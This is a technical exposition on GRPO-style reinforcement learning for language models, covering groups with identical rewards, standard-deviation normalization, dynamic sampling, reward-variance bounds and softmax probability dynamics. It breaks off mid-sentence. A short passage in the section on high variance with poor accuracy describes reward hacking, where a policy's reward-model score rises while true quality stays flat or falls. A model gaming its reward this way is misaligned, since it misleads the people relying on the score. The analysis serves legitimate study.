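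The share of groups with identical rewards also rises during language-model training. Yu, Li and colleagues logged a GRPO run with groups of eight on the MATH dataset, and this share grew from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. In *Act Only When It Pays* (2025), Zheng, Zhou and colleagues found that only about 20% of prompts still produced groups with differing rewards late in the training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports about the same share for models learning to call software tools.

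When the training problems are hard, most groups can have identical rewards at the start of training. In *No Prompt Left Behind*, Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on problems so hard that it initially solved only about 2% of each batch. Across this run and one with a smaller model, between 30% and 99% of the groups in a batch had identical rewards.

If every response gets the same reward in 80% of a batch of 512 groups, about 102 groups determine the update. Averaging over all 512 makes the update about a fifth as large as it would be if every group had mixed rewards and resembled those 102. The update's noise is also about 2.2 times as large relative to its size, because random variation in the sampled responses is averaged over fewer groups.

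### Nearly equal rewards

Exact ties are common with a checker that returns only 0 or 1. A reward model outputs a finely graded number, so its scores are more often nearly equal. Suppose four responses score 0.501, 0.500, 0.500 and 0.500. The mean is 0.50025 and the standard deviation is 0.000433, so the advantages are

(0.501 − 0.50025) / 0.000433 = +1.73 and (0.500 − 0.50025) / 0.000433 = −0.58

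Suppose one response in a group of four scores 0.001 higher than the other three, which are tied. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives these responses the same advantages as a group with one correct response and three incorrect ones. But under the Bradley–Terry model, a difference of 0.001 means that people would prefer the higher-scoring response 50.025% of the time.

*COPO* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that GRPO's advantages approach zero as the variance of the rewards does. This is true without the division by the standard deviation, in which case the advantages here would be +0.00075 and −0.00025. With the division, the squared advantages in a group average 1 unless the rewards are exactly equal, when every advantage is 0. Rounding can make unequal rewards equal. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language-model training, the next number above 0.5 is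 about 0.504, so a score of 0.501 rounds to 0.5 and every advantage in the group becomes 0.

The division can therefore turn a reward model's noise into a full-sized update. If the small differences in reward are unrelated to anything in the responses, these updates average out. But the reward model may also consistently score some phrase or layout slightly higher, and the policy then learns to produce it as fast as it would learn a real difference in quality.

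A KL penalty subtracted from the rewards can cause the same problem. If four correct responses each earn 1 minus a small penalty, their rewards differ only because of the penalties. Dividing by the group's standard deviation σ cancels the penalty coefficient β, so a β of 0.001 gives the same advantages as a β of 0.1.

A large enough constant ε limits the effect. Dividing by σ + ε instead of σ multiplies every advantage by σ/(σ + ε), which is close to 1 when σ is much larger than ε and close to 0 when σ is much smaller.

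| ε | Top advantage, near-tie (σ = 0.000433) | Top advantage, one of four correct (σ = 0.433) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| 0.0001 | 1.41 | 1.73 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 1.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.007 | 1.41 |

An ε of 0.000001 prevents division by zero and shrinks the effects of rounding errors, but it barely reduces the effect of this near-tie on the update. An ε of 0.01 nearly eliminates that effect while leaving ordinary right-or-wrong groups almost unchanged. The right value depends on the reward model's units, since a difference of 0.01 may be noise for one model and meaningful for another.

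### Discarding silent groups and sampling more

*DAPO* introduced dynamic sampling, which discards groups whose responses all get the same reward and samples new prompts until the batch is full of groups with differing rewards. Adding this step when training Qwen2.5-32B raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any of the system's changes. It was the last change added, so the result doesn't show how much dynamic sampling would help on its own.

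If every response gets the same reward in a share s of groups, filling the batch with other groups requires sampling about 1/(1 − s) times as many groups. That is 1.8 times as many at 44% and five times as many at 80%. *DAPO* reports that training time hardly increased, because a few very long responses take up most of the generation time and the model needed fewer training steps. In the simulation by Bay and Yearick, dynamic sampling led to the fastest learning on the hardest prompts, but it needed 3.5 times as many samples.

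Dynamic sampling helps by keeping the number of mixed-reward groups in each batch steady as more prompts produce groups with identical rewards. It adds no information about the prompts it discards. Identical-reward groups contribute zero to the sum, so a larger plain GRPO batch with the same number of mixed-reward groups would give the same reward update, apart from its scale.

In *Learning from Hard Prompts*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) show that discarding groups in which every response gets the same reward can have a side effect on the remaining updates. For groups of eight at a success rate of 10%, it multiplies the average advantage of incorrect responses by 1.92 and leaves that of correct responses almost unchanged. They conclude that the policy learns to avoid wrong answers when it should be exploiting rare correct ones.

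The calculation is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. For such a prompt, 48% of incorrect responses fall in groups where every response gets the same reward, so their advantage is zero. Leaving out those zeros raises the average but doesn't change any advantage in the remaining groups. Gan and colleagues also doubled the advantages of correct responses in groups that were less than half correct, and average accuracy on two Qwen3 models was about 5 points higher than with the best of the other methods. This result supports giving extra weight to rare correct responses, whether or not dynamic sampling had caused a problem.

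### Predicting which prompts will be silent

Dynamic sampling has to generate a group of responses before it can discard it. Zheng and colleagues propose GRESO, which skips some prompts before generation based on their past rewards. In their measurements, more than 90% of the prompts whose responses all got the same reward in one pass through the data had also had uniform rewards in an earlier pass. But about 20% of prompts with uniform rewards later produced differing rewards, so removing such prompts permanently would lose useful training data.

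GRESO therefore skips a prompt with probability 1 − q^z, where z is the length of the prompt's current run of silent groups. If q is 0.5, it skips a prompt half the time after one silent group and 87.5% of the time after three in a row. It adjusts q during training, separately for prompts that are too easy and too hard, to keep about a quarter of the sampled groups silent.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRESO reached an average accuracy of 57.5% with 6.3 million responses, while dynamic sampling reached 57.8% with 13.1 million. One would expect similar accuracy from a method that only saves computation. Over 1,000 training steps, GRESO cut the time spent generating responses from 155.9 hours to 65.5, and total training time from 178 hours to 88.

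*ThinkPrior* (2026) points out that past results don't help with prompts the policy hasn't tried yet. One answer is to train a small model to predict difficulty across prompts. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) reports matching dynamic sampling this way with 31–34% as many responses. *Prompt replay* (2026) instead reuses prompts whose recent groups had mixed rewards. It learned faster than ordinary GRPO at first but leveled off, and the two ended at about the same accuracy.

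### Larger groups

Sampling more responses to the same prompt adds information because it can turn up a rare success or failure, but the compute required grows in proportion to the group size. At a success rate of 5%, a group needs 59 responses to have a 95% chance of containing both successes and failures. At 1%, it needs 299. If the policy never succeeds, a group of any size will contain only failures.

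Bay and Yearick also calculate how large a group must be for GRPO's average update to reach 95% of the magnitude it approaches in large groups. For a prompt with a single parameter, this takes 11 responses at a success rate of 50% and 69 at 5%. A uniform group size therefore samples more responses than necessary for prompts with success rates near 50%, or too few for hard prompts.

The share of groups with identical rewards overstates what small groups lose, however. Suppose the program samples 64 responses to a prompt with a 5% success rate. The rewards are all identical 4% of the time if the responses form one group, while 66% of groups have identical rewards if the responses are split into eight groups of eight. But without division by σ, the average update is still (G − 1)/G of the true gradient, which is 63/64 for one group of 64 and 7/8 for groups of eight.

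Sampling more responses to each prompt also leaves room for fewer prompts if the total number of responses is fixed. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) compared eight responses to each prompt with one response to each of eight times as many prompts, and the single responses gave lower gradient variance. However, they used baselines computed from separate responses, which GRPO doesn't have. GRPO subtracts the group's own mean reward, so a group of one always has an advantage of zero.

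### Giving silent groups an advantage

Subtracting the group mean discards information about whether a response was correct. RL-ZVP, the method in *No Prompt Left Behind*, restores this information by making every response in an all-correct group more likely and every response in an all-incorrect group less likely.

On average, this push has the right direction. If each response in an all-incorrect group gets a weight of −1, such groups contribute

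(1 − p)^(G−1) ∇p

to the average update. At a success rate of 5% with eight responses, that is 0.70 ∇p. But ∇p vanishes as the success rate approaches zero, while the size of each update doesn't. On a prompt that the policy cannot solve at all, lowering the sampled wrong answers only moves probability to other wrong answers.

RL-ZVP scales the push by the entropy at each token, which measures how evenly the policy spread its probability over the possible next tokens. With H for the entropy and H_max for its highest value in the response, a token's advantage is

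+0.1 H in an all-correct group, and −0.1 (H_max − H) in an all-incorrect one

If a response has one token with an entropy of 0.1 and another with an entropy of 2, their advantages are +0.01 and +0.20 when all responses are correct, and −0.19 and 0 when all are incorrect. The aim is to reinforce the points where the policy was choosing between lines of reasoning when the answer is right, and to avoid penalizing them when it is wrong. That high-entropy tokens are the ones that mattered is a guess, since entropy contains no evidence about what made an answer right or wrong.

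Le and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen3-8B-Base. Accuracy is the average over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Responses, relative to GRPO | Gradient steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.0 | 1,056 | 49.9% |
| Dynamic sampling, limited budget | 1.5 | 32 | 35.1% |
| Dynamic sampling, full number of steps | 5.3 | 1,056 | 49.6% |
| GRESO, full number of steps | 4.0 | 1,056 | 49.0% |
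| RL-ZVP | 1.0 | 1,056 | 55.1% |

Dynamic sampling brought no gain over GRPO here, even with five times as many responses. *DAPO* reported an 8-point gain, but with a larger model and several other changes. When the responses in almost every group all get the same reward, discarding those groups leaves very few updates relative to the number of responses generated.

The evidence for RL-ZVP's entropy weights is weaker. On a smaller model and three benchmarks, GRPO averaged 46.8%, RL-ZVP with plain weights of +1 and −1 averaged 46.9%, and the full method averaged 49.9%. But the plain weights were also far larger than most of the scaled ones, so the test doesn't separate the effect of entropy from that of step size. Lowering the scaling factor from 0.1 to 0.05 removed the gain, and raising it to 0.3 brought accuracy below GRPO's. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) later reported that, when training used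 only groups with identical rewards, its own token weighting outperformed RL-ZVP's by an average of 3.2 points.

Han and colleagues instead compare each prompt's average reward with the average for the batch. If the batch averages 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.3, every response gets an advantage of +2 in an all-correct group and −1.33 in an all-incorrect group. This again pushes the whole group uniformly and has the same difficulty on prompts that the policy never solves.

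For all-correct groups, Hu and colleagues add a bonus for correct responses that differ from earlier ones. They add it after the normalization, so the division can't inflate small differences in novelty. On Qwen3-1.7B, the bonus alone raised average accuracy by 4.0 points over GRPO, and the share of problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts by 4.2 points. The bonus favors variety among correct answers and adds no new information about correctness.

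### Partial credit and easier prompts

When every response to a very hard prompt is wrong, differences in reward must come from something other than the final answer. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) splits each hard problem into a chain of sub-questions with checkable answers and gives credit for each one solved in order. With four sub-questions, a response that solves the first two earns 0.25 even if its final answer is wrong, so eight failed responses can earn different rewards. Training Qwen3-8B-Instruct this way raised average accuracy from 55.8% to 65.9%, compared with GRPO on final answers alone. The method requires preparing and checking the sub-questions, and sampling a second group for each hard problem.

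Solutions from a stronger model are another outside source, but they don't always help more. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) compared RL-ZVP with ReLIFT, which fine-tunes the policy on a teacher's solutions to the hardest questions. With two small Qwen3.5 models, ReLIFT did better on image tasks and RL-ZVP on text and video tasks, by about a point or less in each case.

Easier prompts can also help when the policy never succeeds on the hard ones. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) asked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to find the path from the center of a star-shaped graph to a given endpoint. The model never solved graphs with ten branches of ten nodes. Its success rate stayed at zero with Dr. GRPO, as expected, and with three methods designed for rare rewards.

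One of these, VinePPO, scores each reasoning step by how much it changes the success rate of sampled continuations. No continuation succeeded, so every step scored zero. Another method scores steps using a second model's continuations. When that second model could already solve 65% of the hard graphs, advantages were non-zero about half the time, but the policy still failed and often lapsed into repeating characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the two models were too different.

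Replacing half the training data with graphs of five branches and five nodes, which the model could sometimes solve, worked without any change to the algorithm. Learning on these graphs changed the shared parameters enough for the model to start solving the hard graphs, so their groups then contained both correct and incorrect responses.

Training with other easy graphs failed. When the easy graphs had two branches of five nodes each, the model learned to explore only two branches before answering. When they had five branches of two nodes each, it learned to look up the answer in the list of connections instead of searching. In both cases the average training reward leveled off near 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the data and kept failing on the hard half.

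## How far apart a reward model's scores must lie

If the rewards in one sampled group happen to be equal, those in the next group may still differ. The problem is more persistent when almost everything the policy is likely to write earns about the same reward. The expected gradient, which averages over all possible responses, is then close to zero, and drawing more samples estimates it more accurately without making it larger.

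### A bound on the expected gradient

In 2023, Razin and colleagues proved a limit on this gradient for a single prompt. It holds for any policy that chooses its tokens through a softmax, with rewards between −1 and 1:

‖∇J‖ ≤ 6 L γ σ^(2/3)

Here L is the number of tokens in a response, and γ is the most the logits can move per unit of a small change in the parameters. σ is the standard deviation of the reward over all the policy's possible responses, not just a sampled group. The average reward doesn't appear, so the gradient for a prompt can be as small when every likely response has a reward of −0.9 as when every one has a reward of 0.9.

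The proof splits responses into those whose reward is within a distance c of the average and those whose reward is farther away. By Chebyshev's inequality, the farther group has a combined probability of at most σ²/c², so it adds at most 4Lγσ²/c² to the gradient's length. The nearer group adds at most 2Lγc, because its rewards are all within c of the average. Setting c to σ^(2/3) gives the bound.

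Subtracting the average reward J as a baseline gives a shorter proof and a tighter bound. The gradient is the average of (r − J) ∇log π. The norm of ∇log π is at most 2Lγ for every response, and |r − J| is at most σ on average. Therefore ‖∇J‖ ≤ 2Lγσ, and this bound on the gradient shrinks in proportion to σ.

Softmax matters because it limits the length of the score function. Suppose a policy gives probability p = 0.0001 to a response that earns 1, and everything else earns 0, so the reward's standard deviation σ is about 0.01. If p were itself a parameter, the derivative of expected reward with respect to it would be 1. With a softmax, the derivative with respect to the response's logit is p(1 − p), or about 0.0001. Supervised training on the same response would push its logit up at a rate of 1 − p, or 0.9999.

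Adam rescales the gradient but doesn't solve this problem. If the batch also contains a prompt with a success rate of 50%, that prompt's gradient is 0.25, or 2,500 times as large, and multiplying both gradients by the same factor preserves the ratio. Adam scales each parameter separately, so it could help a prompt whose parameters no other prompt affected. But prompts in a language model share parameters, and the prompts with large gradients largely determine the scale.

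### Supervised training as a remedy

Razin and colleagues looked for such prompts in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using GPT-2 and T5-base, two small models from around 2019. In three of the datasets, many inputs had a low average reward and a reward standard deviation near zero. The models often continued the input text instead of doing the task, so all their likely outputs scored badly.

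PPO changed rewards less on inputs whose rewards initially had a small standard deviation. On NarrativeQA, a dataset of questions about stories, the correlation between the initial standard deviation of an input's reward and the change in its average reward was 0.48 with PPO and 0.05 with supervised training.

Poor sampling could also explain slow learning, so the experimenters turned to classification tasks with few enough labels to compute the exact gradient. They first trained networks to spread their probability over several random labels for each input, then rewarded only one label. When that label wasn't among the earlier ones, policy-gradient training failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time even with exact gradients, while supervised training did so quickly. For a simplified linear model, they proved that the time needed grows at least as fast as 1/σ² with policy gradients,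 but no faster than log(1/σ) with supervised training.

They also tried several remedies on NarrativeQA, including a higher temperature, which flattens the policy's probabilities, and an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping them spread out.

| Training method | Average reward on training inputs |
|---|---|
| PPO with default settings | 0.101 |
| Best of three higher learning rates | 0.053 |
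| Best of three higher temperatures | 0.077 |
| Best of three entropy bonuses | 0.080 |
| Supervised training, then PPO | 0.537 |

After a supervised phase with 1% of the labeled inputs and 40% of the usual steps, PPO still reached 96% of the reward it reached after full supervised training. The gain during PPO itself was 5 to 18 times as large with prior supervised training as without it, which supports the explanation based on small gradients. A higher final reward alone would be weak evidence for that explanation, because supervised training teaches the task as well as increasing the reward's spread. None of these experiments used a reward model trained on human feedback.

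### The same ranking with different gaps

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs that it puts in the right order. Accuracy ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Reward variance measures those gaps, for responses that the policy is likely to produce:

Var(r) = ½ E[(r(y) − r(y′))²]

where y and y′ are two independent samples from the policy for the same prompt.

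Suppose a policy has four possible responses, each better than the one before, with true rewards of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. One reward model reproduces these values, and another squeezes them into a narrow range. Both have perfect accuracy. For a tabular softmax policy, the gradient for each logit is the response's probability times its advantage:

| Response | Probability | Wide scores | Gradient | Narrow scores | Gradient |
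|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 0 | −0.12 | 0.50 | −0.004 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.6 | +0.06 | 0.52 | +0.002 |
| Fourth | 0.1 | 0.9 | +0.06 | 0.53 | +0.002 |

The reward variance is 0.09 with the wide scores and 0.0001 with the narrow ones. Without a KL penalty, and with the same small step size, the policy goes through the same changes in both cases but takes 30 times as many updates with the narrow scores.

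In 2025, Razin and colleagues proved a general lower limit on training time, measured as the number of updates times a very small step size. To raise the expected reward by a given amount, training needs at least

t ≥ C / (average reward variance)^(1/3)

The average is over the training prompts under the initial policy. C depends on the desired gain, the response length, the KL coefficient and how strongly the parameters affect the logits. The limit applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score.

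A small initial gradient doesn't prove this by itself, because the gradient could grow quickly once training starts. The proof also shows that low reward variance keeps the gradient's rate of change small. In the example, the minimum training time is about 10 times as long for the narrow scores. A sharper bound for tabular policies is proportional to 1/σ and gives the actual factor of 30. Neither bound guarantees that training is fast when reward variance is high.

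### A perfectly accurate model can be slower

A third reward model gives the four responses scores of 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0.9. It puts the best response first but reverses the order of the other three, so it ranks only three of the six pairs correctly. Its gradient is 0, −0.03, −0.04 and +0.07.

A small step initially raises the true reward at a rate equal to the inner product of the reward model's gradient and the true reward's gradient. This rate is 0.0216 for the wide scores, 0.0007 for the narrow ones and 0.0018 for the half-right model. The half-right model therefore initially raises the true reward 2.5 times as fast as the perfectly accurate model with narrow scores.

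Razin and colleagues proved that, for any initial tabular policy π, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to achieve a given gain. Training with another reward model that ranks almost every pair incorrectly can achieve the same gain in time at most on the order of 1/π(y), where y is a sufficiently good response. In the proof, the accurate model's scores are all close together, while the inaccurate model gives y a score of 1 and every other response a score near 0.

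The inaccurate model still has to rank a good response first, so it is better than its accuracy suggests. If a model correctly ranks only the pairs that include the best of N possible responses, its accuracy is 2/N, which is tiny for language. The theorem shows only that accuracy doesn't determine the speed of training, and accuracy can still be useful. For best-of-N sampling, which generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal because only the order matters.

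### The best reward model depends on the policy

Reward variance also depends on how likely the policy is to produce each response. If two responses are equally good, one reward model might score the first 1 and everything else −1, while another scores the second 1 and everything else −1. A policy that produces the first response 30% of the time and the second 0.01% of the time has a reward variance of 0.84 under the first reward model and 0.0004 under the second. For a policy with those probabilities swapped, the second reward model is better for training. Razin and colleagues used this construction to prove that no ranking of reward models can be right for every policy.

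Their experiments with public reward models support this. They trained policies of about 1 to 3 billion parameters with RLOO, using four reward models of up to 8 billion parameters and a separate reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for the true reward. For a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, RM-Tulu-V2-8B gave the largest gain in true reward, 0.320, and the runner-up gave 0.280. For the instruction-tuned version of the same model, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B gave the largest gain, 0.124, and RM-Tulu-V2-8B gave the smallest, 0.097.

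### Testing accuracy against variance

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues used Pythia-2.8B as the policy. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They made a sixth from ArmoRM by multiplying its scores by 0.001 on half the prompts, which doesn't change how it ranks responses to the same prompt.

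Each reward model's scores were divided by their standard deviation over 5,000 responses to 500 prompts. This makes the total variance 1, so the reward variance is roughly the share that comes from differences between responses to the same prompt. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which don't show which response to a given prompt is better.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy, policy's responses | Accuracy, UltraFeedback responses |
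|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with shrunken scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the perfectly accurate model with shrunken scores raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model beat training on ArmoRM, the measure of success. In longer runs, the true reward leveled off sooner with the learned models and sometimes fell.

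After one epoch, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in true reward was 0.83. For accuracy, averaged over both kinds of responses, the correlation was −0.40. An average of accuracy and reward variance had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures cover only six reward models, and one was designed to be accurate but produce slow learning, which partly explains the negative correlation for accuracy. With Pythia-1B, the correlation was only 0.41 for reward variance alone, but 0.89 for the combined measure.

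### High variance with poor accuracy

Reward variance affects how fast the policy can move, whether or not it moves in a useful direction. If a reward model gave the four example responses the wide scores in reverse order, its reward variance would still be 0.09, but the true reward would initially fall at a rate of 0.0216. This is a case of reward hacking, in which the policy's score improves while what the score is meant to measure stays the same or gets worse.

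A milder case appeared in the experiments with public reward models. These are the results for a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B:

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy, policy's responses | Gain in its own score | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.397 | 73.6% | 0.415 | 0.248 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.453 | 76.3% | 0.418 | 0.272 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.472 | 75.6% | 0.554 | 0.248 |
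| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.552 | 67.4% | 0.870 | 0.243 |

RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance and the lowest accuracy. During training, its score rose twice as much as GRM-Llama-3.2-3B's, but the true reward rose less. Part of the larger rise is due to RM-Gemma-2B's wider spread of scores, since the same change in the policy produces a larger gain when scores are further apart.

### What normalization can restore

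Dividing the scores by each prompt's standard deviation removes the problem in the four-response example. Both accurate models then have a gradient of −0.4, 0, +0.2 and +0.2, and the true reward initially rises at a rate of 0.072, compared with 0.007 for the half-right model. Before the division, the true reward rose 2.5 times more slowly with the perfectly accurate but narrow-scoring model than with the half-right one. After it, the true reward rises about 10 times faster.

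If ε is small enough, GRPO's division would also largely undo the shrinking of scores in the main experiment. Razin and colleagues used RLOO in that experiment and normalized each reward model once for all prompts, so half the prompts kept tiny gradients. The experiment is good evidence about training without per-prompt normalization, but not about GRPO.

The runs with the public reward models used GRPO, apparently with two responses per prompt as in the other runs. If so, the two advantages are always +1 and −1 when the scores differ, so the size of the gap hardly matters, apart from its balance against any KL penalty. RM-Gemma-2B still showed the largest gain in its own score for all three policies, which larger gradients from more widely spread scores can't easily explain.

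Multiplying all rewards by a constant is less useful than normalizing rewards within each prompt, and in preliminary experiments it didn't change the trends. One explanation is that Adam largely cancels a common factor, and gradients from prompts with low reward variance stay just as small relative to those from other prompts. Razin and colleagues warn that scaling amplifies noise in the gradient estimate, but this explanation is less complete because scaling amplifies the gradient by the same factor.

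Normalization can't make up for the rarity of good responses when the policy almost never produces them. For rewards of 0 or 1 with a single correct response, Ge and colleagues prove that the gradient is at most proportional to σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, so it still shrinks in proportion to σ after being divided by σ. At a success rate of 0.01%, dividing by the true σ raises the logit gradient from 0.0001 to 0.01, but at a success rate of 50% the divided gradient is 0.5. With groups of eight, the division only triples the average update, because more than 99.9% of groups contain no success. Supervised training can help here because it directly makes good responses more likely.

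Nor can normalization restore information that the reward model lacks, since it enlarges errors along with real differences.

### Adding noise and counting harmful errors

*ReDit* (2025) cites these theorems as a reason to add random noise to discrete rewards, and reports faster convergence and better performance. The theorems don't support that reasoning. If every response to a prompt earns 0, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the variance of the observed rewards to 0.01, but all the responses still have the same expected reward, so the expected gradient is still zero. If the noise helps, it must do so in some other way, perhaps by making the updates more varied.

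Reward variance is useful only if it reflects real differences between responses, and even that isn't always enough. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints in each response. They compared a reward of 0.5 for each satisfied constraint with a reward of 1 only for satisfying both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, partial credit sometimes led the policy to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward led it to learn both.

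Choosing a reward by its variance alone would lead to the wrong choice in such a case. If the policy initially satisfies one constraint 60% of the time and the other 5%, independently, the reward variance is 0.072 with partial credit and 0.029 without it. In some other cases, however, the policy learned both constraints quickly with partial credit and failed without it.

Shang and colleagues also propose an accuracy measure that depends on the policy. It does not count a ranking mistake if every worse response scores below the policy's average on that prompt, because training is then unlikely to make those responses more probable. In tests with 13 reward models and four language models, the measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

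## Which actions gain probability in a softmax policy

Reward variance limits how fast a policy can change, but it doesn't determine which actions gain probability. In a tabular softmax policy, an exact gradient step, computed from every action's reward without sampling, raises the logits of actions with positive advantages and lowers the logits of actions with negative advantages. An action's probability can still move in the opposite direction from its logit, so a worse-than-average action can gain probability and a correct one can lose it.

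### The rate of change of a log-probability

Under the exact gradient, the logit of action a changes by π(a) A(a) per unit of step size. For a small step, its log-probability changes by that amount minus the probability-weighted average of all the logit changes:

change in log π(a) = π(a) A(a) − Σ_b π(b)² A(b)

Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, give the same formula, multiplied by π(a) so that it describes the probability itself.

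The sum is the same for every action. Because advantages average to zero under the policy, the sum equals the covariance between an action's probability and its advantage. It is positive when the policy's more probable actions tend to have higher advantages. An action then gains probability only if its own term, π(a) A(a), exceeds the sum, so a rare action may not gain probability even if its advantage is positive.

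The expected reward still rises, at a rate of Σ_a π(a)² A(a)², which is never negative. An action with a positive advantage can lose probability, or one with a negative advantage can gain it, only when there are at least three actions and they are not all equally likely.

### A below-average action that gains

The running example contains a mismatch. Its sum is 0.25 × (−0.25) + 0.09 × 0.45 + 0.04 × (−0.05) = −0.024, so each action's log-probability changes by 0.024 more than its logit.

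| Action | Probability | Advantage | Change in logit | Change in log-probability | Probability after a step of size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.125 | −0.101 | 0.449 |
| Second | 0.3 | +0.45 | +0.135 | +0.159 | 0.349 |
| Third | 0.2 | −0.05 | −0.010 | +0.014 | 0.202 |

The third action is slightly worse than average, so its logit falls. But the worst action is also the most common, and its logit falls much further, so some of its probability shifts to the third action. After this step, the expected reward is 0.485 and the third action's advantage is −0.085, and a second step lowers its probability to 0.199.

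### A correct action that loses

A more troubling case has 51 actions. Two of them earn a reward of 1, one with a probability of 0.5 and the other with a probability of 0.01. The remaining 49 have a probability of 0.01 each and earn 0. The expected reward is 0.51, and the sum in the formula is 0.120.

| Action | Probability | Advantage | Change in logit | Change in log-probability | Probability after a step of size 1 |
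|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, correct | 0.5 | +0.49 | +0.245 | +0.125 | 0.562 |
| Rare, correct | 0.01 | +0.49 | +0.005 | −0.115 | 0.0088 |
| Each wrong one | 0.01 | −0.51 | −0.005 | −0.125 | 0.0088 |

The rare correct action loses probability almost as fast as the wrong ones. The policy's success rate still rises from 51% to 57%, but the common correct action accounts for the whole gain.

Longer training doesn't correct this. For two actions with the same advantage A, the logarithm of the ratio π(a)/π(b) changes by A × [π(a) − π(b)]. If A is positive, every step shifts the ratio further toward the more common action. By the time the two correct actions together reach a probability of 90%, the rare one has fallen from 1% to about 0.2%. Among wrong answers, the more common ones lose probability faster.

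*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) also reports that training favors whichever of two correct responses was more likely at the start, both in a simple softmax bandit and in language models. The objective doesn't counteract this because, as *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, training on checkable answers doesn't specify how the policy should divide probability among correct responses.

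The result depends on how the total probability of wrong actions is divided among them. If a single wrong action held all 0.49, its large fall would free enough probability to offset the effect of the common correct action. The sum would be about 0.0001, and the rare correct action's log-probability would rise by 0.0048. When whole responses are the actions, the case with many wrong actions is closer to practice, because a language model can fail at a problem in a vast number of ways.

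### The exact natural gradient

The factor π(a) in the logit change causes all of these mismatches. The natural gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the policy's distribution, removes that factor. Each logit then changes by A(a), and because the advantages average to zero, normalization subtracts nothing to first order:

change in log π(a) = A(a)

In the running example, the changes are −0.25, +0.45 and −0.05, so the third action now loses probability. In the 51-action example, both correct actions gain 0.49 and each wrong action loses 0.51.

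A full step of size α multiplies each probability by exp(α r(a)), then rescales them all to sum to 1. Qu and colleagues use the same rule as an idealized limit of their method, with 1/α as the temperature. Actions with equal rewards keep the same probability ratio, so the common correct action stays 50 times as likely as the rare one. Their probabilities approach 98% and 2%, nearly doubling the rare action's probability.

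Hennes and colleagues call this rule the replicator dynamics, an equation from evolutionary game theory for how a population's strategies spread. They compared the two kinds of update in matching pennies, where a player wins by choosing the same side of a coin as the opponent. The opponent played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails afterwards. Both learners saw the payoff of every action, so sampling did not affect the comparison.

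They measured regret, the gap between the player's total reward and that of the best fixed choice. When they added a third action that always loses, the ordinary softmax learner's regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds, while the regret of Hedge, a step-by-step version of the replicator rule, stayed constant. By the time the opponent switched, tails had become so unlikely that its logit barely rose. The third action even gained probability for a while. Rewards seldom switch like this in language-model training, but an unlikely action also recovers slowly there.

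The exact rule requires the advantage of every action, which no training program has when each action is a whole response. The version that uses sampled actions has other problems, including the risk of settling on a bad action.

### One sampled response

With a single sample, at least the sampled action always moves as its weight indicates. If the weight w is positive, the update raises the sampled logit and lowers all the others, so the action's probability must rise, whatever the step size. If w is negative, it must fall. For a small step, the change in the log-probability of the sampled action a is

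α w [1 − 2π(a) + Σ_b π(b)²]

where the bracket is the squared length of the score function and therefore positive. For any other action c, the change is

α w [Σ_b π(b)² − π(a) − π(c)]

and this bracket can have either sign. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) emphasizes that the logit changes in each update add up to zero, but that leaves open which of the unsampled actions gain. In the 51-action example, rewarding the rare correct action also makes all 49 wrong actions more likely, because the update takes so much from the common correct one.

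These formulas also show how the rare correct action can lose on average when every draw of it helps. With the expected reward as the baseline and a small step, the changes per unit of step size are:

| Action sampled | Chance | Weight | Change in the rare correct action's log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rare correct action | 0.01 | +0.49 | +0.605 |
| The common correct action | 0.50 | +0.49 | −0.125 |
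| One of the wrong actions | 0.49 | −0.51 | −0.120 |
| Average over draws | | | −0.115 |

When the policy draws a wrong action, the update penalizes it and raises the other logits in proportion to their probabilities, by 0.255 for the common correct action and 0.005 for the rare one. The common action then gains more probability than the wrong action loses, so the rare action becomes less likely even though its logit rises.

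### Unsampled responses in a group

When a program samples a group of G responses, the change in the logit of action b is

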